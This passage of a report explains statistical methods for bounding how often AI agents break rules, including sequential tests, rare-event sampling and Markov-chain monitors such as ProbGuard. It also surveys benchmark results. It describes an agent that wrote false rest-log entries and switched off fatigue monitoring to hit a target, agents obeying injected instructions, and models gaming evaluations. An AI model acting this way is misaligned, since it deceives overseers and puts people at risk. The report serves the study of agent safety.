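### The guarantee in statistical model checking

Computer scientists apply the same reasoning in statistical model checking, which tests a formal requirement by simulating a system many times. Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026), in *SMC-ES*, state the guarantee as a theorem. For any allowed failure probability ε and error probability δ, an algorithm exists that either returns counterexamples or returns none. If it returns none, the violation probability is at most ε, with confidence at least 1 − δ. An assessor who samples runs at random can obtain this guarantee from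 n clean runs, where:

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the minimum is again 299.

Curcio and colleagues use the theorem to certify controllers for simulated robots. The theorem supports only the claim that a humanoid robot rarely falls under their controller, though they claim it never does. The guarantee also covers only the simulated environment.

The method requires no knowledge of how the system works inside, so assessors can apply it to language-model agents, although each run may be slow. Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, tried it on a standard simulation of residential segregation in which one simulated resident used a language model to compare itself with its neighbours. Twenty simulations took 8,917 seconds, compared with about two seconds without the language model. At that speed, 299 runs would take 37 hours one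 after another, and 30,000 would take about five months. Running many copies at once shortens the wait but does not reduce the total amount of computation.

### Why repeated runs count for less

It is cheaper to write 50 test scenarios and run each 20 times than to write 1,000 scenarios. But runs of the same scenario tend to turn out alike, so they contain less information than runs of different ones. If each scenario has m runs, and the correlation between outcomes within a scenario is ρ, then n runs are worth roughly this many independent ones:

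Effective runs = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.3, the 1,000 runs provide as much information as 1,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.3), or about 149, independent runs. If none of the 1,000 runs contains a violation, they support an upper bound of about 2 per cent on the probability of a violation, instead of 0.3 per cent.

An extreme case shows why the difference is so large. Suppose the agent breaks a requirement every time in 2 per cent of scenarios and never in the others. Its violation probability is 2 per cent, but 50 randomly drawn scenarios have a 36 per cent chance of including none of the bad ones. All 1,000 runs would then be free of violations, and so would any further runs of the same scenarios. If the correlation between runs of the same scenario is 0.3, even unlimited repetition of 50 scenarios gives only as much information as 50 / 0.3, or about 167, independent runs.

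An assessor can't estimate the correlation from a clean record, because every outcome is the same, and so has to take it from other tests or report a range. For these 1,000 runs, the bound is 0.3 per cent if the correlation is zero and 5.8 per cent if it is one. The formula is based on the variance of an average, so it is only approximate for a clean record.

Rabanser and colleagues repeated scenarios to measure how consistent agents are. A company could likewise repeat scenarios that produced a violation to find out whether the agent fails on them every time or only occasionally. To bound the overall violation rate, it should use its runs on new scenarios instead. Changing the names and amounts in 50 templates would not produce 1,000 independent scenarios.

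### Stopping when the result looks good

The company would misuse the table of run counts if it added runs each time it saw a violation. Suppose it plans 299 runs to show a rate below 1 per cent, sees one violation and extends the test to 473 runs. After a second violation it extends the test to 628, and after a third to 773, and it declares success if the bound falls below 1 per cent at any of these points. An agent with a true rate of exactly 1 per cent would pass this test about 11 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent, because each extension gives it another chance to pass by luck, and with unlimited extensions it would eventually pass.

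*AV-AIVAT* (2026), which presents a method for evaluating agents that play games with hidden information, also warns that an interval computed for a fixed number of trials isn't valid if the evaluator keeps checking it and stops when the result suits them. Stopping early to fail an agent is harmless, though. If the plan requires 299 clean runs, the company can stop at the first violation because the agent has already failed.

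Revising the agent between tests can cause the same error. If a developer tests 20 successive versions, each with a true violation rate of 1 per cent, there is about a 64 per cent chance that at least one completes 299 runs without a violation. The developer should therefore count all the attempts, and test each version on tasks that nobody used to improve it.

A sequential test lets the assessor check the results after every run and stop at any time. To test for a rate below 1 per cent, the assessor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 0.999/0.99 (about 1.009) after each clean run and by 0.1 after each violation. The agent passes if the score ever reaches 20. If the true rate is 1 per cent or more, the score doesn't grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20. An agent with no violations passes after 332 runs, and an agent with one violation passes after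 587. A test with the number of runs fixed in advance would need 299 clean runs, 33 fewer than the sequential test.

A confidence sequence provides a whole series of intervals, one after each run, which are all correct together in at least 95 per cent of tests. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* uses one to decide when a model's violation probability is low enough. After n samples, the interval extends this far on either side of the observed rate:

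rₙ = √( ln(2 log₂(2n) / δ) / (2n) )

With δ = 0.05, the distance after 1,000 samples is 5.5 percentage points. Even with no violations, it would take about 32,000 samples to support a claim that the rate is below 1 per cent. The formula requires so many because it doesn't account for how little a count varies when violations are rare. The source paper applies it to single answers, which take little compute to sample, but the sequential score is far better for whole agent runs. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds its evaluation methods on a more general form of such scores, in which the evaluator in effect bets against a hypothesis and rejects it after winning enough.

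### Making rare violations common

Estimating a very small probability takes even more runs than bounding it, because the assessor has to see the event several times. For an event with a probability of one in 100,000, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) puts the requirement at about a million plain samples, which would produce about ten occurrences.

Importance sampling reduces the number by running an altered agent that breaks the requirement more often. The assessor then weights each run by how likely it was under the original agent compared with the altered one:

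Weight = P(trajectory under the original agent) / P(trajectory under the altered agent)

Suppose the invoice agent pays without asking in 0.01 per cent of runs, and an altered version does so in 10 per cent. If the alteration makes each violation 1,000 times more likely, each violation gets a weight of 0.001. In 500 runs of the altered version, the assessor would see about 50 violations. The estimate would be 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 0.01 per cent, with a typical error of 13 per cent of that value. The assessor would need more than 500,000 runs of the original agent to get the same precision.

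The environment's probabilities cancel out of the weight because they are the same for both agents. The weight is then the product of the probability ratios for every choice the agent makes in the run, which can vary greatly between runs. If one run's ratio is 5 per cent higher than another's at each of 200 choices, its weight is about 17,000 times as large, so a few runs with large weights may determine the estimate. The altered agent may also find one way to break the requirement and neglect others, in which case the estimate is usually too low.

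Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, address these problems by changing a language model's weights. They train the model to produce the rare event more often, while limiting how far it departs from the original. Their rarest events, such as the appearance of a particular token, had probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion. For these events the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training counted. The estimates were still imprecise, and on the smaller model 95 per cent of those for the rarest events were within a factor of about 16 of the true value.

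Yang and colleagues intended the method for agents but tested it on text from two small models, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. A company that buys access to a commercial model usually can't change its weights or see all the probabilities the calculation requires.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters the model more lightly, by steering its internal activations towards the unwanted behaviour. It compares estimates from 500 steered samples with those from 10,000 plain ones. For estimating how often models flattered users or made up facts, steering was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size. These behaviours also appeared in single responses, not in agent runs.

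### Reaching a rare violation in stages

Multilevel splitting leaves the agent unchanged and spends the runs on situations that have already begun to go wrong. The assessor defines a ladder of stages that lead to the violation. For an unapproved payment, they might be that the manager has not replied, the supplier threatens legal action, the agent opens the payment tool, and the agent orders the payment. The assessor saves the runs that reach a stage and starts new ones from those saved points. As Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, explain, this turns one tiny probability into a product of larger ones:

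P(violation) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 | stage 1) × P(stage 3 | stage 2) × P(stage 4 | stage 3)

If each of four stages has a 10 per cent chance of following from the one before, the probability of a violation is 0.01 per cent. With 500 runs at each stage, the estimate for each stage has a relative error of about 13 per cent, and their product has a relative error of about 27 per cent. Without splitting, 2,000 runs would have an 82 per cent chance of showing no violation.

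The real error is larger than in this ideal case, because only about 50 runs survive each stage and the 500 runs that follow share many of their histories. The assessor also has to save and restore the whole environment, including the mailbox, the database and any simulated people. A poorly chosen set of levels wastes runs or misses routes to the violation. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) finds that the method's efficiency in timed systems depends strongly on where the levels are.

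For language models, researchers often lack an obvious measure of how close a run is to a violation. *SCARCE* (2026) learns one from a safety model's internal states and uses it to estimate how often users would succeed in getting forbidden output. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling* shifts its runs towards promising partial outputs from the unchanged model. Parulekar and Liu tested splitting on very small models with one, two or four layers. Their rare event was a particular token being the model's most likely next token. A rival method tended to overestimate, so it did better than splitting when underestimates were penalized much more heavily than overestimates. A safety regulator might prefer it for that reason.

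A related approach starts the agent in prepared states instead of waiting for ordinary runs to reach them. Suppose someone wants to manipulate the invoice agent into a four-step fraud: creating a false supplier, entering an order, recording a false approval and paying. The assessor prepares the state before each step and gives the agent ten attempts from there. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates what the assessor can conclude if all 40 attempts fail. The result depends on whether the fraudster has to start again after each failure.

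If staff undo everything after a failed step, the fraudster must complete four steps in a row. The clean record then gives 97.5 per cent confidence that the probability of completing the fraud is at most 1 per cent over 169 attempted steps. If the false supplier and order stay in the database after a later step fails, the same record supports that limit over only ten attempted steps.

The calculation requires that no step is easier in deployment than in the prepared test, whatever happened before it. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and stress that the test doesn't check it. It isn't enough for the assumption to hold on average, because if some fraudsters know a phrase that works at every step, fraudsters could succeed at all four steps much more often than the separate average rates suggest.

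### Extrapolating from near misses

An assessor can also forecast rare violations from the riskiest tasks in a test, even if no test run went badly wrong. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start by measuring each query's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. They convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest scores. A result from the statistics of extreme values suggests that the logarithm of a score's rarity falls roughly on a straight line:

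ln(1/n) = a × score + b

Here one query in n scores at least this high. The researchers fit a and b to the ten scores and extend the line to larger n. Suppose one invoice in 100 has a violation probability p of at least 0.1 per cent, and one in 1,000 has at least 1 per cent. On the line through these two points, −ln p shrinks by a third with every tenfold increase in n. The forecast is therefore about 5 per cent for the riskiest invoice in 10,000 and 13 per cent for the riskiest in 100,000.

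Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. They used 900 queries to forecast the risk from the riskiest of 90,000, and 86 per cent of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72 per cent of their forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten, and 34 per cent were too low. They also forecast how models with different instructions would answer multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power. They caution that such answers may not reflect behaviour in open-ended use.

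The forecasts cover at most a thousandfold increase in scale, and the test queries came from the same source as the ones being forecast. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used a more varied set, real user prompts marked as toxic, to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. Their forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tested. They explain that if a kind of input is too rare to appear in the test, the line describes only the ordinary inputs.

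Their remedy is to train the model so that its worst cases follow the line. This reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, and by a factor of 14 in a simulated grid where an agent had to reach a goal without stepping on rare traps. The grid experiment is the closest of these rare-event experiments to measuring a violation probability over a trajectory, because the agent took a series of actions. But the agent moved around a small artificial world and did not use a language model or office software.

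The researchers could often calculate the probability of a specific reply directly from the model, and otherwise sampled 100 to 500 replies per query. Applying the forecast to an invoice agent would take more runs, because an assessor would have to run a single invoice thousands of times to estimate a violation probability of 0.1 per cent.

### How low a rate can testing establish?

In 1993, Butler and Finelli argued that testing can't establish the very low failure rates demanded of life-critical software. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a program meets aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, testers would need to run it for three billion hours without a failure, which would take about 340,000 years on one machine. Butler and Finelli also rejected multiplying the failure rates of redundant programs to estimate their combined failure rate, because nobody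 could verify that the programs fail independently to the degree required.

Agents are easier to test in one respect, since a company can run thousands of copies at once, but cost limits the total number of runs. Showing that an agent meets the company's strict yearly target, about one violation in 2.4 million invoices, would take about 7.2 million runs without a violation. At 20 cents a run, the test would cost about 1.4 million euros, and the company would have to repeat it for a new version. A judge with 99 per cent specificity would also wrongly flag about 72,000 of those runs as violations.

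Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by asking what a person should believe after a long record without violations. Suppose an assessor initially considers every violation rate from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely. After n clean runs, the chance that the next n are also clean is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about one half. After a year of 24,000 clean test invoices, the assessor should therefore give only about even odds of another clean year.

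The usual reply is that a company has evidence before it starts testing. It may know that the payment tool rejects unapproved orders, that engineers have reviewed the tool's code, and that an earlier version processed thousands of invoices without a violation. Suppose this evidence justifies a 90 per cent belief that the design has eliminated unapproved payments, and a 10 per cent belief that the rate is 0.1 per cent or more. After 747 runs without a violation, the probability that the rate is 0.1 per cent or more falls to 5 per cent. Without the prior evidence, it takes 2,995 such runs to reach 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 0.1 per cent.

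Test results are much weaker evidence when the two possible harm rates are close together. Kaur compares a rate of 0.1 per cent with one of 0.05 per cent. A clean result on 520 prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by only 0.77, so an assessor who began with even odds would still give it a 43 per cent chance. A test that better separates safe agents from unsafe ones would help more. If a skilled attack succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe agents but only 10 per cent of safe ones, one failed attack cuts the odds that the agent is unsafe by a factor of nine. Kaur chose these success rates as an illustration, and an assessor would have to measure them on agents already known to be safe or unsafe.

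The starting belief needs the same scrutiny. If the evidence justified only a 50 per cent belief that the payment tool works, the company would need 2,943 clean runs instead of 747, almost as many as with no prior evidence.

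## Can the probability be calculated from a model of the agent?

An assessor can calculate the probability of a violation from the probabilities of individual steps, instead of counting violations in whole runs. In probabilistic model checking, the assessor reduces the agent's possible situations to a finite set of states, estimates the probability of moving from each state to the next, and calculates the probability of ever reaching a state that violates a requirement.

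### Solving for the chance of a violation

Suppose the invoice agent has drafted a payment above 10,000 euros. It asks for approval 90 per cent of the time, and the run then ends without a violation. The other 10 per cent of the time, it skips the approval step. After a skip, it pays 20 per cent of the time and otherwise returns to the draft, where it faces the same choice again.

Let x be the chance that a run now at the draft ends in an unapproved payment. Then:

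x = 0.1 × (0.2 + 0.8x)

This simplifies to 0.92x = 0.02, so x is about 2.2 per cent. The first pass through the draft contributes 2 percentage points, and the returns to the draft add the rest.

Larger models have one such equation for every state. The chance of a violation from state s is the average of the chances from the states that can follow it, weighted by how likely each one is:

x(s) = Σ P(s → s′) × x(s′)

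The value of x is 1 for a bad state and 0 for a state from which the agent can no longer reach one. Programs such as PRISM and Storm solve these equations, which gives the chance of reaching a bad state from every intermediate state. Just after a skip, for example, the chance of an unapproved payment is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.022, or about 22 per cent. The 2.2 per cent is a violation probability in Faroldi's sense, while the 22 per cent is close to the running score that Kaptein and colleagues want a monitor to compute.

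A model like this is called a Markov chain. It assumes that the next state depends only on the current one, not on how the agent got there.

Fitting a chain to recorded runs adds no evidence beyond the runs themselves. Suppose the 10 and 20 per cent come from 920 recorded runs, in which the agent reached a draft 1,000 times, skipped approval 100 times and paid without it 20 times. Counting the bad runs gives 20 in 920, or 2.2 per cent, the same as the chain. The two methods always agree if the assessor fits the chain to complete runs and uses the observed frequencies unchanged.

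A chain is more useful for questions that counting can't answer. Suppose the company adds a warning after each skip, and tests that start just after a skip show that the agent now pays anyway only 5 per cent of the time. If the warning changes nothing else, the company can use the equation to get a violation probability of about 0.6 per cent without a new set of full runs.

### Learning a chain from recorded runs

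A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the most faithful chain would have a state for every text the model might have written so far. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, built such chains for a few tokens after a short prompt. In one experiment, they kept the most likely tokens at each step until these covered 80 per cent of the probability, up to a maximum of 15 tokens, and put all other continuations into an end state. Even so, a chain for the five tokens after "The player won because" had about 260,000 states and took more than 13 hours to build and check. If each step keeps 80 per cent of the probability, the chain covers about a third of it after five steps, so the calculated chance of an event is a lower limit on the true chance.

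An agent's run may contain many thousands of tokens, so a usable model needs much coarser states. Few researchers have built one. Of the 38 studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, 13 use temporal logic and only one, on a system called ProbGuard, uses a probabilistic model. Their search in May 2026 missed ten studies, which they found when they repeated it in September. One of these, on AgentGuard, also uses a probabilistic model.

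*Pro2Guard* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes software, later renamed ProbGuard, that reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts. For a simulated household robot controlled by a language model, the facts might be whether a fork is in the microwave and whether the microwave is on. The state in which both are true is unsafe. The software counts how often each state follows another in recorded runs and uses the counts to calculate the chance of reaching the unsafe state. Here that chance is 4 per cent at the start and 34 per cent once the fork is inside. When the chance exceeds a chosen threshold, the software can stop the agent, ask the user, or prompt the language model to reconsider.

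Wang, Sun and colleagues give an error bound for the calculated probability. If the software has recorded enough transitions out of every state, the result is within a chosen margin of the true value, with a chosen confidence. In their ten-state example, a margin of five percentage points at 99 per cent confidence requires about 1,087 recorded transitions from one of the states. That margin is too wide to be useful when the violation probability is about 2 per cent. By the same formula, a margin of half a percentage point would require about 98,500 transitions from that state.

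The bound compares the learned chain with a supposed true chain that has the same states, so it covers the error from limited data but not the error from treating the agent as a Markov chain. It also assumes that the recorded transitions are independent. The researchers admit that this is an idealisation, but defend it on the grounds that each run starts with a new task and setting. That is a good reason for treating different runs as independent, but not for treating the steps within a run that way.

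They tested the software on household tasks, some of which led to hazards such as metal in a microwave:

| Control | Runs that reached an unsafe state | Runs that completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| AgentSpec, which applies fixed rules | 19.8% | 59.4% |
| ProbGuard, stop at a 10% chance | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| ProbGuard, stop at a 50% chance | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| ProbGuard, reconsider at a 10% chance | 14.1% | 47.7% |

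Stopping early prevented nearly all unsafe outcomes, but mostly because the robot no longer finished its work. Stopping at 50 per cent was worse than the fixed rules on both measures. The paper's summary reports 80.4 per cent task completion for the "reconsider" setting, but this is a percentage of the tasks completed without any control, not of all tasks.

The second test used a simulated self-driving car in seven scenarios that involved collisions or breaches of traffic law. ProbGuard predicted the violation in all seven with a threshold of 30 per cent, between 0.8 and 39 seconds ahead, but in only one with a threshold of 70 per cent. The reported results don't show how often it raised false alarms on safe drives, and the lower threshold may produce many. For one scenario, the paper lists three states in which the car is still driving, with collision probabilities of 42, 47 and 57 per cent,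 all high enough to raise the alarm at the lower threshold.

Neither test checked whether the predicted probabilities were accurate, for example by seeing whether the agent reached the unsafe state in about 34 per cent of the cases where the software predicted 34 per cent. The software needs a separate chain for each task or environment. It can't directly represent time limits, so a developer would have to add the days remaining to the state to model the answer requirement. Wang, Sun and colleagues left out assistants that use email, calendars and banking tools because the standard tests for them contain little randomness. Their results are therefore weak evidence about an invoice agent.

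### Updating the model while the agent works

Like any measured rate, a learned chain can go out of date. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) proposes software that keeps updating the chain while the agent runs. The software records each tool call as a move between states that the developer has defined, and updates the frequencies of those moves. It recalculates the probabilities at intervals and can alert a person or intervene when one of them crosses a limit.

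Koohestani illustrates the idea with RepairAgent, an agent that fixes software bugs using 14 tools. Its states include "Understand the bug", "Try to fix the bug" and a successful fix. From the learned model, the software can calculate the chance of a fix and the expected number of steps until the agent finishes. A very high expected number suggests that the agent is stuck in a loop. The paper is a proof of concept and doesn't report how accurate these predictions are. Koohestani acknowledges that developers must define the states by hand, that rechecking a complex model may be slow, and that observing runs proves nothing about paths the agent hasn't taken.

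AgentGuard uses a Markov decision process, which separates the agent's choices from the chance events that follow them. Such a model gives a range of probabilities, depending on what the agent chooses. The software can report the highest, but this may be far above the probability for the agent's actual behaviour. If skipping approval were a free choice in the invoice model, the worst case would be an agent that skips every time. The equation would become x = 0.2 + 0.8x, so the agent would be certain to make an unapproved payment eventually. To get back to 2.2 per cent, the assessor has to include how often the agent actually skips.

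Continuous updating is also slow to reveal a change if the software gives all observations equal weight. Suppose the agent skips approval for 100 of its first 1,000 drafts, and a new version then skips it for 30 per cent of drafts. After another 100 drafts, the estimate from all 1,100 is only 11.8 per cent. Koohestani suggests using learning algorithms designed for changing environments, which usually give recent observations more weight.

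### Checking every reachable situation

An assessor can calculate the probability without recorded runs if someone can describe the environment completely and ask the agent what it would do in each situation. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) do this in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* for policies without memory, in which the language model sees only a description of the current state.

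The program describes the starting state in a prompt and reads an action from the model's reply. It then uses the description of the environment to find every state that could follow, and repeats the process for each new state until there are no more. Storm calculates the exact probability of reaching a bad state in the resulting chain.

One study tested five small open models in three toy environments. In the first, a taxi had to reach a petrol station before running out of fuel. The taxi was certain to run out with three of the models and never did with the other two.

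In the second, the player had to cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole, but only a third of moves went in the intended direction. Four models fell in with a probability of 96 to 98 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for a program trained for the task by trial and error. The fifth, Mistral 7B, never fell in, but it had no chance of completing the task, because it could reach only four squares of the four-by-four grid and the shortest route to the goal passes through seven.

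In the third, a simplified stock market, one model had a 15 per cent chance of bankruptcy and three had none. The check of the remaining model hadn't finished after five hours.

These results are exact only under narrow conditions. Gross and colleagues fixed the random seeds so that a model always gave the same reply to the same prompt. The probabilities therefore come only from the environment, such as the slippery ice. The largest chain they checked for a language model had 691 states. To apply the method to the invoice agent, someone would have to write down the probability of every possible reply from managers and suppliers, and the agent would have to act without remembering its earlier steps.

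### When the chain misdescribes the agent

Most agents reread their earlier steps before taking a new one, so one skipped approval may make another more likely. Tian and colleagues found that even a correct earlier step can make a later violation more likely.

Suppose the invoice agent skips approval 10 per cent of the time at the first draft, but 50 per cent of the time once it has skipped before. The chance of an unapproved payment is then 3.3 per cent from the first draft and 16.7 per cent from any later one. A chain with a single draft state, fitted to complete runs, would give 3.3 per cent for both. That is correct for whole runs, but a monitor using the chain would underestimate the risk at a later draft by a factor of five.

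The assessor can correct this by treating "first draft" and "draft after a skip" as separate states. But each yes-or-no fact added to the state can double the number of states. Ten facts can give up to 1,024 states, and 20 can give more than a million. The assessor needs data on every state the agent might reach.

Coarse states can also hide differences between tasks. Suppose the agent skips approval on 2 per cent of new drafts for most suppliers and 82 per cent for the one in ten who press for payment, an average of 10 per cent. A chain that uses the average still gives a violation probability of 2.2 per cent. Solving the equation separately for each group gives 0.4 per cent and 48 per cent, or 5.1 per cent overall. The average gives too low a result because the agent usually skips approval again when it returns to a draft for a supplier who is pressing for payment.

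ProbGuard's model of the car may have a similar problem. It gives a nearly stationary car with no pedestrian or priority traffic ahead a 47 per cent chance of eventually colliding. Wang, Sun and colleagues suggest that hidden objects may explain this probability. If so, the model uses the same state for both safe and dangerous situations.

Transitions that never appear in the recorded runs are even harder to estimate. With unadjusted frequencies, the chain gives them a probability of zero, which may be wrong. ProbGuard therefore adds a small constant to the count of every transition that the developer considers possible. Suppose the agent has been in a state 100 times and four next states are possible, but it has only ever moved to three of them. Adding 1 to each count gives the fourth a probability of about 1 per cent, while adding 0.1 gives about 0.1 per cent, so the estimate depends almost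 entirely on the constant. A transition that the developer has wrongly ruled out, such as the agent writing its own email tool, keeps a probability of zero however large the constant is.

### Bounding the risk from component failures

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* uses the failure rates of individual components instead of a learned chain. Suppose two filters check every outgoing email, and each misses 1 per cent of leaks. If they fail independently, 0.01 per cent of leaks get past both. But both may have trouble with the same kinds of text. If nobody knows how their failures are related, the chance that both miss a leak could be as high as 1 per cent, because they might miss exactly the same leaks. The paper gives the example of an agent that runs the same redaction tool twice on a file. The second run misses whatever the first one missed, so it doesn't reduce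 the risk.

In a longer example, an agent redacts file A, combines it with file B and sends the result to an outside company. File A has a 90 per cent chance of containing sensitive data and file B a 20 per cent chance. The redaction tool fails 10 per cent of the time. If these events are independent, the chance of a leak is 27.2 per cent. In the worst case, every redaction failure occurs when file A is sensitive and file B is not, and the chance of a leak rises to 10 + 20 = 30 per cent.

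To find this worst case in general, the method first records how each tool passes on or removes sensitive data. It then considers every combination of facts, such as "file A is sensitive" and "redaction failed", and finds the probabilities for these combinations that make a leak most likely while still agreeing with the known rates. The number of combinations doubles with each added fact, so the exact calculation soon becomes too slow to use during a run. A faster version tracks only the probabilities of single facts and pairs of facts. Because it imposes fewer constraints, its result can be higher than the exact worst case but never lower.

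The bound is valid only if the failure rates are valid. The paper recommends estimating them from tests, with Clopper-Pearson upper bounds like those used for whole agents. It allows for an attacker who knows the tools, the rules and the failure rates, and who can influence what the agent reads, but it assumes that the attacker can't make the tools fail more often. This is a strong assumption for a text filter, because an attacker who finds wording that the filter always misses can use it every time. According to the paper, the assumption is justified if a tool receives only trusted inputs or can resist manipulation, but the paper doesn't test the assumption.

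The main experiments used recorded agent runs, 197 from a collection of command-line tasks and 377 from a collection of tool-using tasks, excluding runs too complex for the exact calculation. The researchers generated the failure rates at random. The faster method blocked every action whose exact worst-case risk exceeded the chosen limit, and at least 98 per cent of the actions it blocked had a risk above that limit. The method took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average. On the command-line tasks, a simulation that assumed independence missed 30 to 40 per cent of the actions that should have been blocked.

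Much of that gap arose because the simulation drew each uncertain rate from anywhere in its range, whereas the worst-case method could use the top of the range. When the simulation also used the top, it missed only 4 to 17 per cent. These experiments measure agreement with the exact bound, so they don't show how many real leaks the method would prevent.

The calculation also covers only the path the agent has taken so far and its next proposed action. To get a violation probability for whole runs, an assessor would still need to know how likely the agent is to take each path.

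The paper acknowledges that its bound can approach 100 per cent on long runs, even when the individual rates are very small. For example, when each of 100 emails has a 1 per cent chance of leaking data, the chance of at least one leak is 63 per cent if the leaks are independent, and up to 100 per cent if they aren't. The bound also requires someone to specify in advance what every tool does with sensitive data, which isn't possible for scripts that an agent writes during the run.

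## What violation rates have been measured so far?

Researchers have reported violation rates for AI agents ranging from zero to more than 80 per cent. In most of the tests, every run is designed to include a temptation, an attack or a dangerous decision. An agent that breaks a rule in 40 per cent of such runs may still be very unlikely to break one in ordinary work if these situations seldom arise.

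### When the rules stand in the way of a target

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in 40 scenarios where following the rules would make them miss a performance target. Nineteen of the scenarios are in healthcare. In a logistics scenario, the agent manages trucks delivering vaccines to 47 distribution centres within 12 hours, and its target is to deliver more than 98 per cent on time. Bad weather has put the trucks three hours behind, and the drivers' compulsory rest would make 38 trucks late. The agent's instructions mention that the compliance check only confirms that rest entries are in the log, not that they are genuine. In one run, the agent wrote false rest entries and switched off driver fatigue monitoring.

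Every scenario has two versions. In the mandated version, the user insists on a result, such as a purchase order passing the budget audit. In the incentivised version, the user says only that passing would be great. Each model runs every version once, for a total of 80 runs of at most 50 steps each. Language models then score the agent's conduct from 0 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counts as a violation.

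In February 2026, the benchmark covered 12 models, with violation rates from 1.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 71.4 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. A later revision replaced nine of the 12 with their successors and found rates from zero to 62.8 per cent. Six of the results show the range:

| Model | Incentivised | Mandated | Overall | 95% interval (overall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% | 0% | up to 9% |
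| Llama 4 Maverick | 16% | 17% | 16% | 8–26% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25% | 18% | 21% | 10–34% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 28% | 45% | 36% | 24–50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45% | 43% | 44% | 30–58% |
| Grok 4.20 | 56% | 69% | 63% | 49–76% |

The intervals are wide because there are only 40 scenarios. The two versions of a scenario share most of their content, so Li and colleagues resampled whole scenarios instead of single runs. For the same reason, Claude Opus 4.7's 80 runs without a violation count as only 40 observations. The limit of 9 per cent applies to the chance that a new scenario of this kind would produce a violation in at least one version.

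Newer models did not reliably have lower violation rates than older ones. When the same judges scored old and new models, the rate rose by about 23 percentage points from Grok 4.1 to 4.20 and by about 15 from GPT-5.1 to 5.5. In the other seven model families, the interval for the change included zero. Neither edition of the benchmark covers OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra.

The measured violation rate depends on the protocol as much as on the model. Llama 4 Maverick's rate fell from 33.8 per cent in the February edition to 16.2 per cent in the revision, although the model was the same. The February edition used a single judge, GPT-5.1. The revision takes the median score of up to four judges and excludes any judge that would be scoring its own runs. Any two of the new judges agreed on whether a run was a violation in 87 to 95 per cent of cases. The fall must come from changes in how the researchers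 ran or judged the test, so a provider free to choose its protocol could have halved its reported rate without changing the agent.

The judges also have to decide whether the agent intended any misconduct. Li and colleagues reserve scores of 3 and above for intentional misconduct and give a careless mistake a 2. An invoice agent that paid 14,200 euros because it overlooked the approval rule would therefore not count as a violator on their scale. It would still count as one under Faroldi's measure, because the approval requirement concerns only what the agent did. Intent is also hard to establish from a record. OpenAI (2026) acknowledges in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that its measure of whether the model games its evaluations currently covers only the reasoning the model writes out.

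The benchmark therefore estimates the chance that an agent knowingly breaks a rule within 50 steps when the rule conflicts with the agent's target. Li and colleagues describe the scenarios as a stress test and warn that the intervals don't estimate rates in deployment. Suppose one invoice in 500 puts the invoice agent in such a conflict, and it breaks a requirement in 44 per cent of those cases. The conflicts then add about 0.09 percentage points to its violation probability per invoice. To use the benchmark's rate, the company would have to know how often the conflict arises, which the benchmark doesn't measure.

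The main obstacle to a more precise result is the need to write more scenarios. Showing a rate below 1 per cent would take about 300 scenarios without a violation, more than seven times as many as the benchmark has. The full set of tests, with 21 models and all the judging, cost only about 1,500 to 2,500 dollars, or roughly one dollar per run.

### When someone attacks the agent

Risky-Bench, whose 15 rules for food-delivery, in-store and travel agents appeared earlier, adds an attacker to every task. Zheng and colleagues considered five places where an attacker could interfere: the user's request, the information the agent finds in its surroundings, its memory, the output of its tools, and its governing instructions. Each combination of place and service has 50 tasks, for a total of 750. Every attack is meant to make the agent break one particular rule, and a run counts as a violation only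 if the agent breaks that rule.

Averaged over all tasks, the seven agents broke the targeted rule 25 to 60 per cent of the time. The margin of error on each average would be about three percentage points if the tasks were independent, but it is probably larger because many tasks share a rule or a method of attack.

Violation rates also varied widely around the average. When the attacker hid instructions in product descriptions for in-store services, Claude Haiku 4.5 broke the targeted rule in 16 per cent of tasks and Gemini 3 Flash in 14 per cent. Four agents exceeded 80 per cent in tests where the attacker controlled tool outputs or governing instructions. Each of these figures comes from few runs. For example, seven violations in 50 tasks is a rate of 14 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 6 to 27 per cent.

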